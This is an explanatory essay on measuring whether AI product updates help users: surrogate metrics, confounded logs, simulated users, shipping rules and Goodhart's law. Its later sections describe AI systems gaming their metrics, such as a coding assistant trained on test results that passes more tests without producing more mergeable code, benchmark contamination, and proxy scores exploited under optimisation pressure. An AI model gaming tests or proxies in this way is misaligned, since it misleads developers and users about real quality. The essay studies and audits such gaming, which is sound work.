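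*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) traces this approach, now known as **prediction-powered inference**, to older statistical work on surrogates and missing outcomes. A prediction helps because a model trained on vast amounts of other data can pick up patterns that a researcher couldn't learn from a few hundred labels, even though the prediction contains no information beyond the text of the request and answer.

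Bad predictions can make the simple formula worse than using no predictions. Suppose outcomes and predictions each have a variance of 100, and the correlation between them is 0.3. Their difference has a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 30 = 140, so the correction is noisier than the labels. If the analyst multiplies the predictions by 0.3 throughout the formula, this variance falls to 91.

Ji and colleagues go further by using the labelled data to learn the average true outcome for each combination of prediction and type of person. For example, a model might predict diagnoses from scans without knowing patients' ages, and this step can adjust its predictions for each age group. Ji and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone, even if the adjustment is imperfect.

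All of this depends on choosing the labelled answers at random. A company that learns outcomes only from customers who reply to a follow-up message does not have a random sample. If customers whose problems went away are more likely to reply, the second row of the table will be too high. The comparison between versions will also be wrong if the update changes who replies.

### Logs in which users chose their own model

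An expert can label an answer that nobody has used, but a user's outcome exists only if that user received the answer. Developers already have millions of such outcomes in their usage logs. But in many products users choose the model themselves, so confounders can bias comparisons between models.

Suppose a news app offers two summarisers, one brief and one full. Half of its readers are generous raters, who give the brief summaries 8 and the full ones 9. The other half are strict and give them 4 and 5. Every reader therefore rates the full summaries one point higher. But 80% of generous readers choose the brief model and 80% of strict readers choose the full one. In the logs, the brief model averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, while the full model averages 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The worse model appears 1.4 points better, and more log entries would not change this.

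Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, correct the bias with a small experiment in which the company assigns models at random. In the example, this would give averages of 6 and 7. A small experiment is imprecise when there are many models to compare, so their method makes each randomised rating count for more than one model:

1. Use the randomised ratings to learn how readers on average rate a given summary of a given article.
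2. Run every model again on stored articles.
3. Predict the rating of each new summary and average the predictions for each model.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replayed outputs are enough to recover each model's average effect. The logs can reduce random error. For instance, they can provide a first estimate of how people rate summaries, which the randomised ratings then correct.

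The proof assumes that the model affects readers only through its text, so a difference in speed would violate this assumption. It also requires the replayed outputs to resemble ones that people rated in the experiment. Finally, it assumes that, for a given stored request, the user's hidden traits don't affect the output. This last assumption is plausible for a single summary, but not for a long conversation in which the user's replies shape what comes next.

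Jin and Syrgkanis compared several versions of the method on 48 news articles summarised by 20 models. They measured regret, the shortfall in quality between the model a method recommends and the best one for that article, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 log entries and only 20 randomised ratings, the experiment alone had a regret of 0.017, compared with 0.013 for the best method that used logs. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better. Using the uncorrected logs worked about as well as the best method in these cases, so the confounding did little damage. But it worked less well than the experiment when the scoring was changed to give much credit only to nearly perfect summaries. An AI judge supplied the ratings, and the researchers resampled them to build both the logs and the experiment, so the results show how the estimators behave but don't measure how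 real readers fared.

Some developers try to evaluate a new system without running it, by taking logged answers from the old system and giving more weight to those the new system would have been likely to write. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on their five systems. Even after they stabilised the weights, the method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than chance. The old system rarely wrote the kind of answer typical of the new ones, and the estimated likelihoods were also unreliable.

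### Simulated users

A cheaper way to get responses to a new version of a product is to have a language model play the users. The experimenter gives the model a user profile, shows it one version and records its response. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one. They tried this on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of headline experiments. The raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, but calibrating them against human results closed the gap.

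Asking the model only once for each profile can hide an effect, because its response varies from one run to the next. If this random variation is as large as the variation that the two versions cause, a linear calibration based on single responses estimates only half the true effect. Averaging ten responses raises the estimate to about 91% of the true effect. In one simulation with deliberately heavy noise, the true effect was 0.30. Single responses gave an estimate of 0.02, and averages of 200 gave 0.28.

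Collecting more simulated responses can't correct the error that arises when simulated users react differently from real ones. The method needs the surrogate index's surrogacy and comparability assumptions, with the simulated response replacing the short-run measures. Persson and colleagues test surrogacy on past experiments by checking that the mean residual is zero for each version. They point out that passing this test on past changes does not establish that surrogacy holds for a new one, and that only human outcomes can show whether it does.

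Simulated users are therefore least reliable for novel changes, which is where companies most want to use them. A company with hundreds of past headline tests can calibrate simulated readers and use them to screen another headline, but it could also predict the result fairly well from its records. A company adding a year-long memory of each pupil's mistakes to an AI tutor has no comparable human results. A language model simulating a pupil could give favorable feedback on the feature, but the company would have no data on whether real pupils who say they like it go on to learn more or come to depend on the tutor.

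## Do past gains on an evaluation predict gains for users?

A developer who has run many A/B tests can check how earlier updates changed both the score and the outcome for users. If the updates that raised the score most also helped users most, a score gain from the next update is evidence that it will help them too. Statisticians call this **trial-level surrogacy**, which means that effects on the surrogate (here, the score) predict effects on the outcome across many experiments. **Unit-level surrogacy** is Prentice's criterion that, within a single experiment, the outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate.

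### Two surrogates in breast cancer

Cancer researchers test trial-level surrogacy by collecting many randomised trials. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on survival on the other. They then fit a straight line to the points and calculate R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the line accounts for.

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) compare two surrogates in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. One is "complete response", which means that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. The other is "disease-free survival", the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.

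| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | Patients | Link among patients | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | Event-free survival | 12 | 11,955 | Hazard ratio 0.44 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 | 21,480 | Correlation 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

Both surrogates predict how individual patients will do. Patients with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of those without one. But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably lead to longer event-free survival. Critics objected that there were only 12 trials and that the trials compared very different treatments. Even so, the relation is weak at best, because the upper end of the interval is only 0.25.

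Disease-free survival passed, although the 0.85 excludes one outlying trial, and the two measures agree partly because a death counts towards both. The surrogate saves years, since 20% of these patients relapse or die within about 6 years, while it takes about 13 years for 20% to die.

Complete response could have failed as a surrogate for survival because a drug affected survival by another route, or because of a confounder. Buyse and colleagues put more weight on the possibility that doctors give stronger drugs after surgery to patients who did not have a complete response. If those drugs work, a treatment with a lower response rate can lead to the same survival as one with a higher rate. A company could create the same problem by having human agents take over every conversation that an AI judge graded badly. The worse version of its assistant would send more customers to human agents,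 who would then fix the customers' problems.

### Product updates as trials

Schultzberg applies this approach to AI products by treating each update as a trial. In the main example, an AI judge decides whether a support assistant's replies to test questions resolve the problem correctly. An A/B test measures the outcome, which is the share of real customers whose problem is resolved without a human agent or further contact within seven days. Because the judge and the A/B test cover different conversations, the company can check only trial-level surrogacy, not unit-level surrogacy. The trial-level check needs only two numbers from each update.

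Schultzberg proves that either kind of surrogacy can hold without the other. The first example in the proof applies to an AI tutor whose developer tests four updates, each in a different subject.

| Subject | Exercises added | Marks per exercise | Change in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Grammar | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Chemistry | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| History | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Suppose that in each subject the update affects marks only through the number of exercises, and that nothing confounds the relationship between exercises and marks. Pupils who do the same number of exercises then get the same marks on average with either version, so unit-level surrogacy holds in all four experiments. But the average change in marks is zero both for updates that add one exercise and for updates that add two, so knowing how many exercises a fifth update adds would not help the developer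 predict whether marks will rise.

In the opposite case, every update raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but individual scores also vary at random, independently of how the user fares. Two users with the same score but different versions then have different expected outcomes, because the one with the old version got that score by luck. Prentice's criterion therefore fails in every experiment, even though the developer can infer exactly how much each update helps from the change in the average score.

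### How noise hides the relation

A company can only estimate the true effect of an update. Its evaluation uses a limited number of test questions and its A/B test uses a limited number of users, so both estimates are noisy. This noise makes a score that predicts user gains well look like a poor predictor.

In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 across updates, and the true effects on the resolution rate have a variance of 0.09. The true R² is 0.6. Noise adds a variance of 1 to the measured score effects and 0.09 to the measured outcome effects. Real differences between updates therefore account for 4 / 5 = 0.8 of the variation in the measured score effects and 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5 of the variation in the measured outcome effects. The company would find an R² of

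0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might abandon a useful score. Adding more past updates would only make it surer of the wrong figure.

The company can correct this because it knows roughly how noisy each estimate is. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, noise inflates the variances but leaves the covariance between the effects alone. The squared covariance is 0.6 × 4 × 0.09 = 0.216, so

- measured R² = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24
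- corrected R² = 0.216 / [(5 − 1) × (0.18 − 0.09)] = 0.6.

The correction removes the bias but still needs a long record of past updates. In simulations with 200 past updates, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13. The corrected one averaged 0.53, with a typical error of about 0.17. The subtraction also doesn't remove the error that arises when a judge is harsher on one version than the other.

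The errors are related when a company measures score and outcome on the same users. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of clickbait. People who click more also buy more, but changes that make content more like clickbait can raise clicks and lower sales. Suppose that the true effects on clicks and sales each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, while the noise has variances of 2 and a covariance of +1. The slope of the measured sales effects on the measured click effects is then

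(−0.5 + 1) / (1 + 2) = +0.17,

although the true slope is −0.5. The company would wrongly conclude that changes that raise clicks tend to raise sales. Subtracting the noise from both the covariance and the variance gives (0.5 − 1) / (3 − 2) = −0.5, the correct answer. A company can estimate the noise precisely from its whole user base.

Bibaut and colleagues tried this on 96 comparisons of a treatment group with a control group at Netflix, each with estimated effects on a short-term and a long-term metric. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million, so the noise mattered even in very large tests. The subtraction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%. Since nobody knows the true covariance, they measured that bias against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments.

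Ignoring correlated errors can make a score look like a nearly perfect predictor. In Schultzberg's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.98. A company therefore has to correct for the overlap if its AI judge grades the same conversations that its A/B test measures.

### When to ship without an experiment

A company can use the corrected figures to decide which updates need an A/B test. Schultzberg proposes shipping an update if the chance that it fails to help is at most 10%, dropping it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and testing it otherwise.

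To calculate these chances, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects on score and outcome follow a joint normal distribution across updates. For a new update with a measured score gain of X, the predicted effect on the outcome is

average outcome effect + slope × (X − average score effect).

The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of measured score gains, or √0.216 / 5 = 0.093. In the example, past updates raised the score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points on average, so

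predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (X − 0.5).

True effects vary around this prediction with a variance of 0.09 − 0.216 / 5 = 0.0468, which is a standard deviation of 0.216 points. A normally distributed effect has a 10% chance of falling below zero when its mean is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. The company should therefore ship when the predicted effect is at least 0.277 and kill when it is at most −0.277. Solving for X gives

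- ship if the score rises by 2.94 points or more;
- kill if it falls by 3.02 points or more;
- run an A/B test in between.

About 14% of updates qualify for release and 6% for rejection. The other 80% still need an experiment, even though this score predicts outcomes better than many others do. The next table shows the results for weaker and stronger relations between score and outcome.

| True R² | Ship above | Updates shipped | Updates killed | Shipped updates that don't help |
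|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

The last column is below 10% because only an update exactly at the threshold has a 10% risk. If teams keep adjusting each update until it just passes, more updates will be near the threshold and the average risk will rise. A more precise evaluation lowers the threshold, from 2.94 points to 2.36 if the standard error of the score gain falls from 1 point to 0.5.

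Real companies have to estimate these figures from their own records. In simulations where each company had 200 past updates and a 5% limit on the share of shipped updates that didn't help, that share averaged 3%, but 13% of the companies exceeded the limit. With 100 past updates, 20% exceeded it.

The rule limits how often a company ships an update that fails to help, but not how much harm such an update does. That may be acceptable for card-delivery questions, where effects are small, but less so for medical questions, where a single bad update could do serious damage.

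### The rule applied to Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the procedure on the Upworthy archive of experiments, which showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. Schultzberg started with 4,873 tests and removed 1,050 from a period when the randomisation had failed, along with tests that had too few views. This left 183 tests, and Schultzberg used one headline change from each. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it described what readers would get.

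The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise was not the main reason it was so low, because real differences accounted for an estimated 93% of the variation in measured rating effects and 74% of the variation in measured click effects. The company could have shipped a headline without a test only if its rating had risen by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore required an A/B test for every change, which was suitably cautious given that the score predicted so little.

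The result is weak evidence about readers' welfare, because the judge rated informativeness and the outcome was clicks. A headline that reveals the main point may serve readers better but get fewer clicks, because some readers no longer need to open the article. The weak relation could mean that the judge rates headlines poorly, or that it accurately rates something clicks don't measure.

### Which past updates are comparable?

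All of this assumes that the next update comes from the same population as the past ones. In cancer research, one such relation weakened over time. In 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 between effects on survival without tumour growth and effects on overall survival. When those trials were run, patients whose tumours had started growing again had only one family of drugs to turn to. A later analysis of 22 trials gave an R² of 0.46. Better drugs for later stages may have weakened the relation, because overall survival then depends more on what patients receive after the trial treatment stops working.

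Mixing different kinds of update can also create a relation that is useless for decisions. Suppose that a company's wording changes lower both score and outcome by 3 units on average, while its model upgrades raise both by 3. Within each kind, the effects on score and outcome each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is 0. When the company pools the two kinds, each variance becomes 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance becomes 9, so

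R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

The pooled figure reflects only the gap between upgrades and wording changes, so it does not help the company choose between two wording changes. Schultzberg regards validating benchmarks across models as an extreme case of this error, because the models differ very widely in ability.

In a simulation with two kinds of update, the R² was 0.72 for one kind and 0.02 for the other. The company used the pooled relation and a 5% limit on the share of shipped updates that don't help. It shipped about 10% of the second kind, and 10.6% of those shipped didn't help. Schultzberg recommends defining the kinds of update before looking at the data, comparing the slopes between kinds, and checking predictions on updates left out of the calculation. But narrow definitions leave few updates of each kind. The Upworthy changes fell into ten kinds with 9 to 27 examples each, too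 few to establish a relation for any kind. The checks can also miss kinds that nobody has recorded. When one simulated update in five came from a hidden group with a weaker relation, 26% of shipped updates didn't help, although the limit was 10%.

The relation between evaluation gains and gains for users can differ widely within one company, as it did for Nubank's customer-support assistants. Gupta and colleagues measured satisfaction by asking customers right after a conversation whether they would recommend the service.

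| Assistant | Fall in judges' failure rates | Gain in satisfaction measure |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20 to 25 points | 37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limit | 15 and 11 points on two criteria | 4.5 points |

Each assistant had its own judges, so the assistants' failure rates can't be compared point for point. Nubank could not have predicted the result for debt management from its experience with card delivery. All five assistants in the study improved on both measures, which is encouraging about the direction of effects but not their size.

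Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation across versions of the card-delivery assistant, but they give no coefficient and don't correct for noise. The versions are also not independent trials, because later ones kept many features of earlier ones and the plot compares every version with the same baseline. If one early change brought a large gain in both measures, each later version that kept it would appear to confirm the correlation. Comparing each version with the one before it would count each change once.

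They also warn that a company can raise satisfaction with its assistant by passing difficult or frustrated customers to humans. This probably doesn't explain the card-delivery result, because the share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 29 points.

Another concern is that Nubank screened out weak versions. Schultzberg shows that screening updates by their scores can make a score look better than it is. The score effects of the remaining updates cover a narrower range, so subtracting the usual amount of noise can remove more variation than the data contain. In one example with a true R² of 0.6, the corrected estimate is 1. A company can adjust for the screening if it knows the rule it used, but it may be unable to reconstruct an informal rule that nobody wrote down.

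### Random audits

When a company releases updates based on scores alone, it stops learning how those updates affect users. In Schultzberg's example, the company would run A/B tests only when the score change was between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large score gains stopped helping users, the results of the remaining tests would change little.

Schultzberg proposes randomly selecting some of the updates cleared for release and running an A/B test on them anyway. The company can run the test during the release by keeping a small share of users on the old version, so an audit need not delay the release. In the example, audited updates should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. If the average gain is well below that, the company should go back to testing every update.

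A simulation compared companies with and without audits, each considering 150 updates per period. From the seventh period, any true score gain beyond 2 points lowered the expected benefit to customers instead of raising it. The company without audits kept shipping about 19 updates per period, and 31% of them didn't help. Monitoring its remaining A/B tests detected the change in only 1.7% of runs. A company that audited 40% of its releases detected the change in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods. It shipped 23 harmful updates after the change, compared with 59 for the company without audits.

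If the company audits 40% of releases, it avoids experiments on about 14% of its updates instead of 20%. It would also have to audit some rejected updates to find out whether it was discarding good ones, which means giving some users a version it expects to be worse.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Companies often have several possible scores and can use past experiments to choose among them. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-run effect:

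quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects).

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose a writing app can use either finished documents or daily visits as a proxy for long-run satisfaction. True effects on finished documents have a correlation of 0.9 with true effects on satisfaction, compared with 0.5 for daily visits. But finished documents are noisier, so daily visits could be the better proxy in a small experiment.

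| Proxy | Noise ratio, small test | Quality, small test | Quality with ten times the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished documents | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Daily visits | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

In the small test, the company does better with daily visits, although they are less closely related to what it wants. With ten times as many users, it should switch to finished documents. Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies, with weights that depend on the size of the experiment. The math is the same as for choosing an investment portfolio, so two proxies that carry the same information don't both get large weights.

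The researchers tested the method on 307 past A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three metrics chosen by experts. On tests left out of the calculation, the new combination of metrics had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method of combining them and 0.26 for the best single metric. These are modest figures for experiments with roughly one million to 100 million users. In the researchers' model, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured proxy effect and the true long-run effect have the same sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the errors presumably involve updates that make little difference either way.

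A company can also compare rules for deciding which updates to launch by estimating how much each rule would have improved the outcome in the past. Adding up the measured effects of the updates a rule would have launched gives a biased estimate. Suppose that 100 updates have no effect, but by chance half appear to raise the outcome by one point and half appear to lower it by one. A rule of launching every update that appears to help would seem to have gained 50 points when it gained nothing. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It also affects rules based on a proxy if chance raises the measured proxy and outcome together.

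Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid overstating the winning version's gain by splitting the users in each experiment. They use some users to pick the winner and the rest to measure its gain. On 123 past A/B tests at Netflix, they estimated that a new decision rule would have increased the total gain in the company's main metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

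Adding up gains in this way lets large benefits offset many small harms. A company may accept that for revenue, but for users' health it may prefer a rule like Schultzberg's, which limits the chance that any one release fails to help.

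## Does the link between score and outcome survive optimisation?

A company's record of past updates shows how a score related to outcomes given how the company used the score at the time. If developers then train and select harder on that score, they may change the relationship. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that in the early 1970s several central banks targeted measures that had a stable relationship with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording of **Goodhart's law**, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

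As a universal rule this is too strong, since developers do build better systems by training on scores.

### How a target loses its link to the goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link can fail. The mildest is regressional, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a score equals the outcome plus noise, and the two have equal variance. A version that scores 4 points above average then has an expected outcome only 2 points above average, so the gain is real but half as large as it seemed. Two of the others are extremal, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation no longer holds, and adversarial, in which somebody with other aims exploits the metric.

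The causal case arises when someone intervenes instead of merely selecting. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams for it:

- **Shared cause.** Arrows run from X to the goal and from X to the metric, and somebody changes X. For example, a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which affects pupils' marks on two different tests.
- **Intermediary.** An arrow runs from the goal to X and another from X to the metric, and somebody changes X. Suppose that correct answers tend to cite sources and that a judge rewards citations. A developer who makes the system cite sources in every answer raises the score without making any answer more correct.
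- **Metric manipulation.** Somebody sets the metric itself, like a teacher who alters the grades.

A change in a shared cause can destroy the correlation between two measures without doing any harm. Suppose pupils' marks on two tests both depend on X, which has a variance of 3 across pupils, and each test adds its own noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between the marks is 3 / 4 = 0.75. If the teacher raises every pupil's X to the level of the best pupil's, average marks rise on both tests, but the correlation falls to zero because the marks now differ only through noise. In the earlier example of quality and padding, update B harmed every user, yet the correlation stayed at 0.94. A change in the correlation is therefore a poor sign of whether optimisation is helping.

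Update B resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. In the diagram, the metric has a second cause, such as padding, that hardly varied before anyone rewarded the metric, and people start to change it once they have a reason to. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, proposes a different set of causal structures, including "mirror confounding", and likewise concludes that a model trained without knowledge of the causal structure can end up misaligned with its true goal.

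### Gaming and improvement

People also respond to scores that others use to judge them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this may contribute more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but it has encouraged gaming if skilled engineers merely happen to contribute more.

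Formally, the improvement that a rule causes is

I = E[Y after people respond to the rule] − E[Y].

A rule incentivises improvement if I is positive and gaming otherwise. Under this definition, update B in the padding example is gaming because the outcome falls by 0.8. Update A is an improvement, even though two of its three points of score gain came from padding, so a developer needs to know the size of I as well as its sign.

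Miller and colleagues show that checking only whether a rule rewards a cause of the outcome can mislead. In a version of their example, practice raises skill, skill raises homework marks, and a school rewards only the marks. Pupils can also raise their marks directly, by getting help. Let *x* be the extra practice a pupil does and *z* the marks gained, which are worth one unit of benefit each. The effect on skill depends on how much effort it takes to both practise and get help.

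| Cost to the pupil | Extra practice | Gain in marks | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 − xz + z² (practice makes marks easier to raise) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| x²/2 + z²/2 (the two are unrelated) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| x²/2 + xz + z² (the two compete for time) | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The rule and the gain in marks are the same in all three rows. A score that is only a by-product of the outcome can therefore still be a good target if the easiest way to raise it is to improve the outcome. Likewise, if developers can raise a benchmark score most easily by making a model reason better, they will have an incentive to do so until they find an easier way.

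Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can reliably design incentives for improvement must have solved a causal inference problem. Suppose two variables, A and B, are correlated because one affects the other, but the data do not show which. Suppose also that a procedure can take any target and either return a rule that raises it or report that no such rule exists. If B is the target and people can change only A, the procedure will return a rule if A affects B, and report that none exists if B affects A, since changing A would then leave B unchanged. The result shows which variable affects the other, and repeating the test for each pair of linked variables gives the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram.

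The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. That fails if, say, an extra hour with a tutor helps half the pupils and harms the other half equally. Miller and colleagues argue that a plausible story is not enough to settle the causal problem. For example, rewarding employees for punctuality sounds like a way to raise productivity, but they note that the evidence suggests otherwise. They do not claim that the problem is unsolvable, and experiments can often settle it, including ones that vary the scoring rule itself.

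### Audit tests

Schools face this problem when officials reward or penalise them for exam results. Teachers can raise marks by teaching the subject better or by drilling pupils on the kinds of question the exam repeats. Researchers can distinguish these effects with an **audit test**, which covers the same subject but carries no reward or penalty. Real learning should raise marks on both tests, while drilling should mostly raise marks on the official exam.

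Suppose that over three years, schools facing penalties improve by 0.40 standard deviations on the official exam and by 0.10 on the audit test, while schools without penalties improve by 0.05 on both. The gains associated with the penalties are 0.35 and 0.05, so a seventh of the apparent gain carries over to the audit test. This comparison is valid only if the two groups of schools would otherwise have followed the same trend, pupils try as hard on a test that doesn't count, and the two tests cover the same material. If the official exam includes fractions and the audit test doesn't, better teaching of fractions will look like drilling for the exam.

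AI developers prepare for tests too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three routes by which information about a test can reach a model. Test questions, or items from the same source, can appear in the training data. Training examples can also closely resemble test questions without repeating them, so a search for matching text misses them. Finally, a developer can submit many versions to the same test and keep the one that scores best, which tunes the system to that test even if nobody trained it on the questions.

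An evaluator can check for memorised questions by writing new ones to the benchmark's original specification. If an update gains 8 points on the public questions and 3 on the new ones, something other than ability probably produced part of the gain on the public questions. Comparing the two gains is safer than comparing the two scores, because the new questions may be harder. But the new questions have the same format as the originals, so this check can't detect gains from practice with that format.

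### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, took the opposite approach and trained every model extensively on the test's task. They distinguish the widely condemned practice of training on test questions from "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test's task or format during training. They consider the latter acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

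They tested 56 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than chance, N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The coefficient θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

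The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models, some of which had started at chance level, improved much more than the newer ones. The newer models' estimated lead became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests.

Nobody had assigned models at random to be new or old, so the newer ones might have differed in other ways. Two experiments make test preparation a more convincing explanation. In one, the researchers gave extra task training to copies of the older models only. The copies then led the originals by slightly more than the real newer models did, and further training of both groups removed the lead. The other experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had shown no unfair advantage.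 When the researchers rewrote these as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, the advantage appeared. Skill with the format would explain this better than memorised questions, because the content of the questions was the same in both versions.

Equal training might also have hidden real differences in ability, as intensive coaching can bring weak and strong pupils to the same mark. But models trained with more computing power still did better afterwards, so equal training did not erase every difference.

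Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between benchmarks by Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Average agreement between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

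The higher agreement between benchmark rankings makes it easier to choose a model for further training. After equal training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and this factor may largely reflect the models' size. But the agreement doesn't show that the benchmarks track users' welfare, because each ranking is compared only with rankings from other benchmarks.

A lead that vanishes after equal training may still have value. A pupil who asks for help with a word problem gets the model as its developer released it. If training on similar problems has made its answers more reliable, that pupil benefits, even though an older model could have caught up with the same training. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as released remains useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy. Comparing models after equal training measures their potential, but researchers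 would have to measure pupils' outcomes to find out whether preparing a model for a mathematics benchmark helped them.

### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks usually count a solution as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. Software maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether code is readable, fits the existing design and will be easy to change later. We can therefore use their decisions to audit the tests.

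In an invented example, a coding assistant passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 30 of those 50 solutions. After more training on test results, it passes 65, and maintainers would merge 31 of them. The score has risen by 15 points, but maintainers would merge only one more solution than before. A developer who assumed that they would still merge 60% of passing solutions would have expected nine more.

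Maintainers have different standards and sometimes reject good code, so they should also judge some human-written changes that their projects once accepted, without knowing which changes are human-written. If they now accept only 80% of these, and are equally strict with good code from either source, the figures of 30 and 31 might become 37.5 and 38.75. This narrows the gap between passing and mergeable code but leaves the gain from the update at about one solution. Maintainers should also review some solutions that failed, because working code can fail tests. If the old version wrote many such solutions and the new one writes few, part of the 15-point gain comes from meeting the tests' particular requirements.

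A maintainer's decision is closer to what a programmer wants than a test result is, but the maintainer makes it just by looking at the code. It may not be clear whether the code saved anyone work until somebody has to change it months later.

| Audit | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly written questions | Memorised questions | Practice with the format |
| Equal task training | Unequal preparation | Whether the preparation helped users |
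| Maintainers' judgement of passing code | Qualities that the tests ignore | Problems that appear after merging |

### How hard to optimise

To find how far they can optimise a score before the true outcome gets worse, researchers typically increase the optimisation pressure on a proxy step by step and plot the true reward, which may rise to a peak and then fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as the change in true reward from the peak to the point of maximum pressure.

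A simple model produces such a curve by selection alone. In the model, a product generates several drafts of an answer and shows the user the one with the highest score. Draft quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals quality, except that one draft in a thousand happens to contain a phrase that earns 20 extra points. The phrase itself neither helps nor harms the user.

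| Drafts per answer | Chance that the phrase appears | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 14.0 | 1.4 |

With 1,000 drafts, the winner usually contains the phrase, so the product has in effect stopped selecting for quality. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 more than triples the average score, while quality falls by 0.9. Rare, very large errors make the curve turn down. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric equal to the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law holds only weakly if the error is normally distributed, as in the regressional case, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the metric.

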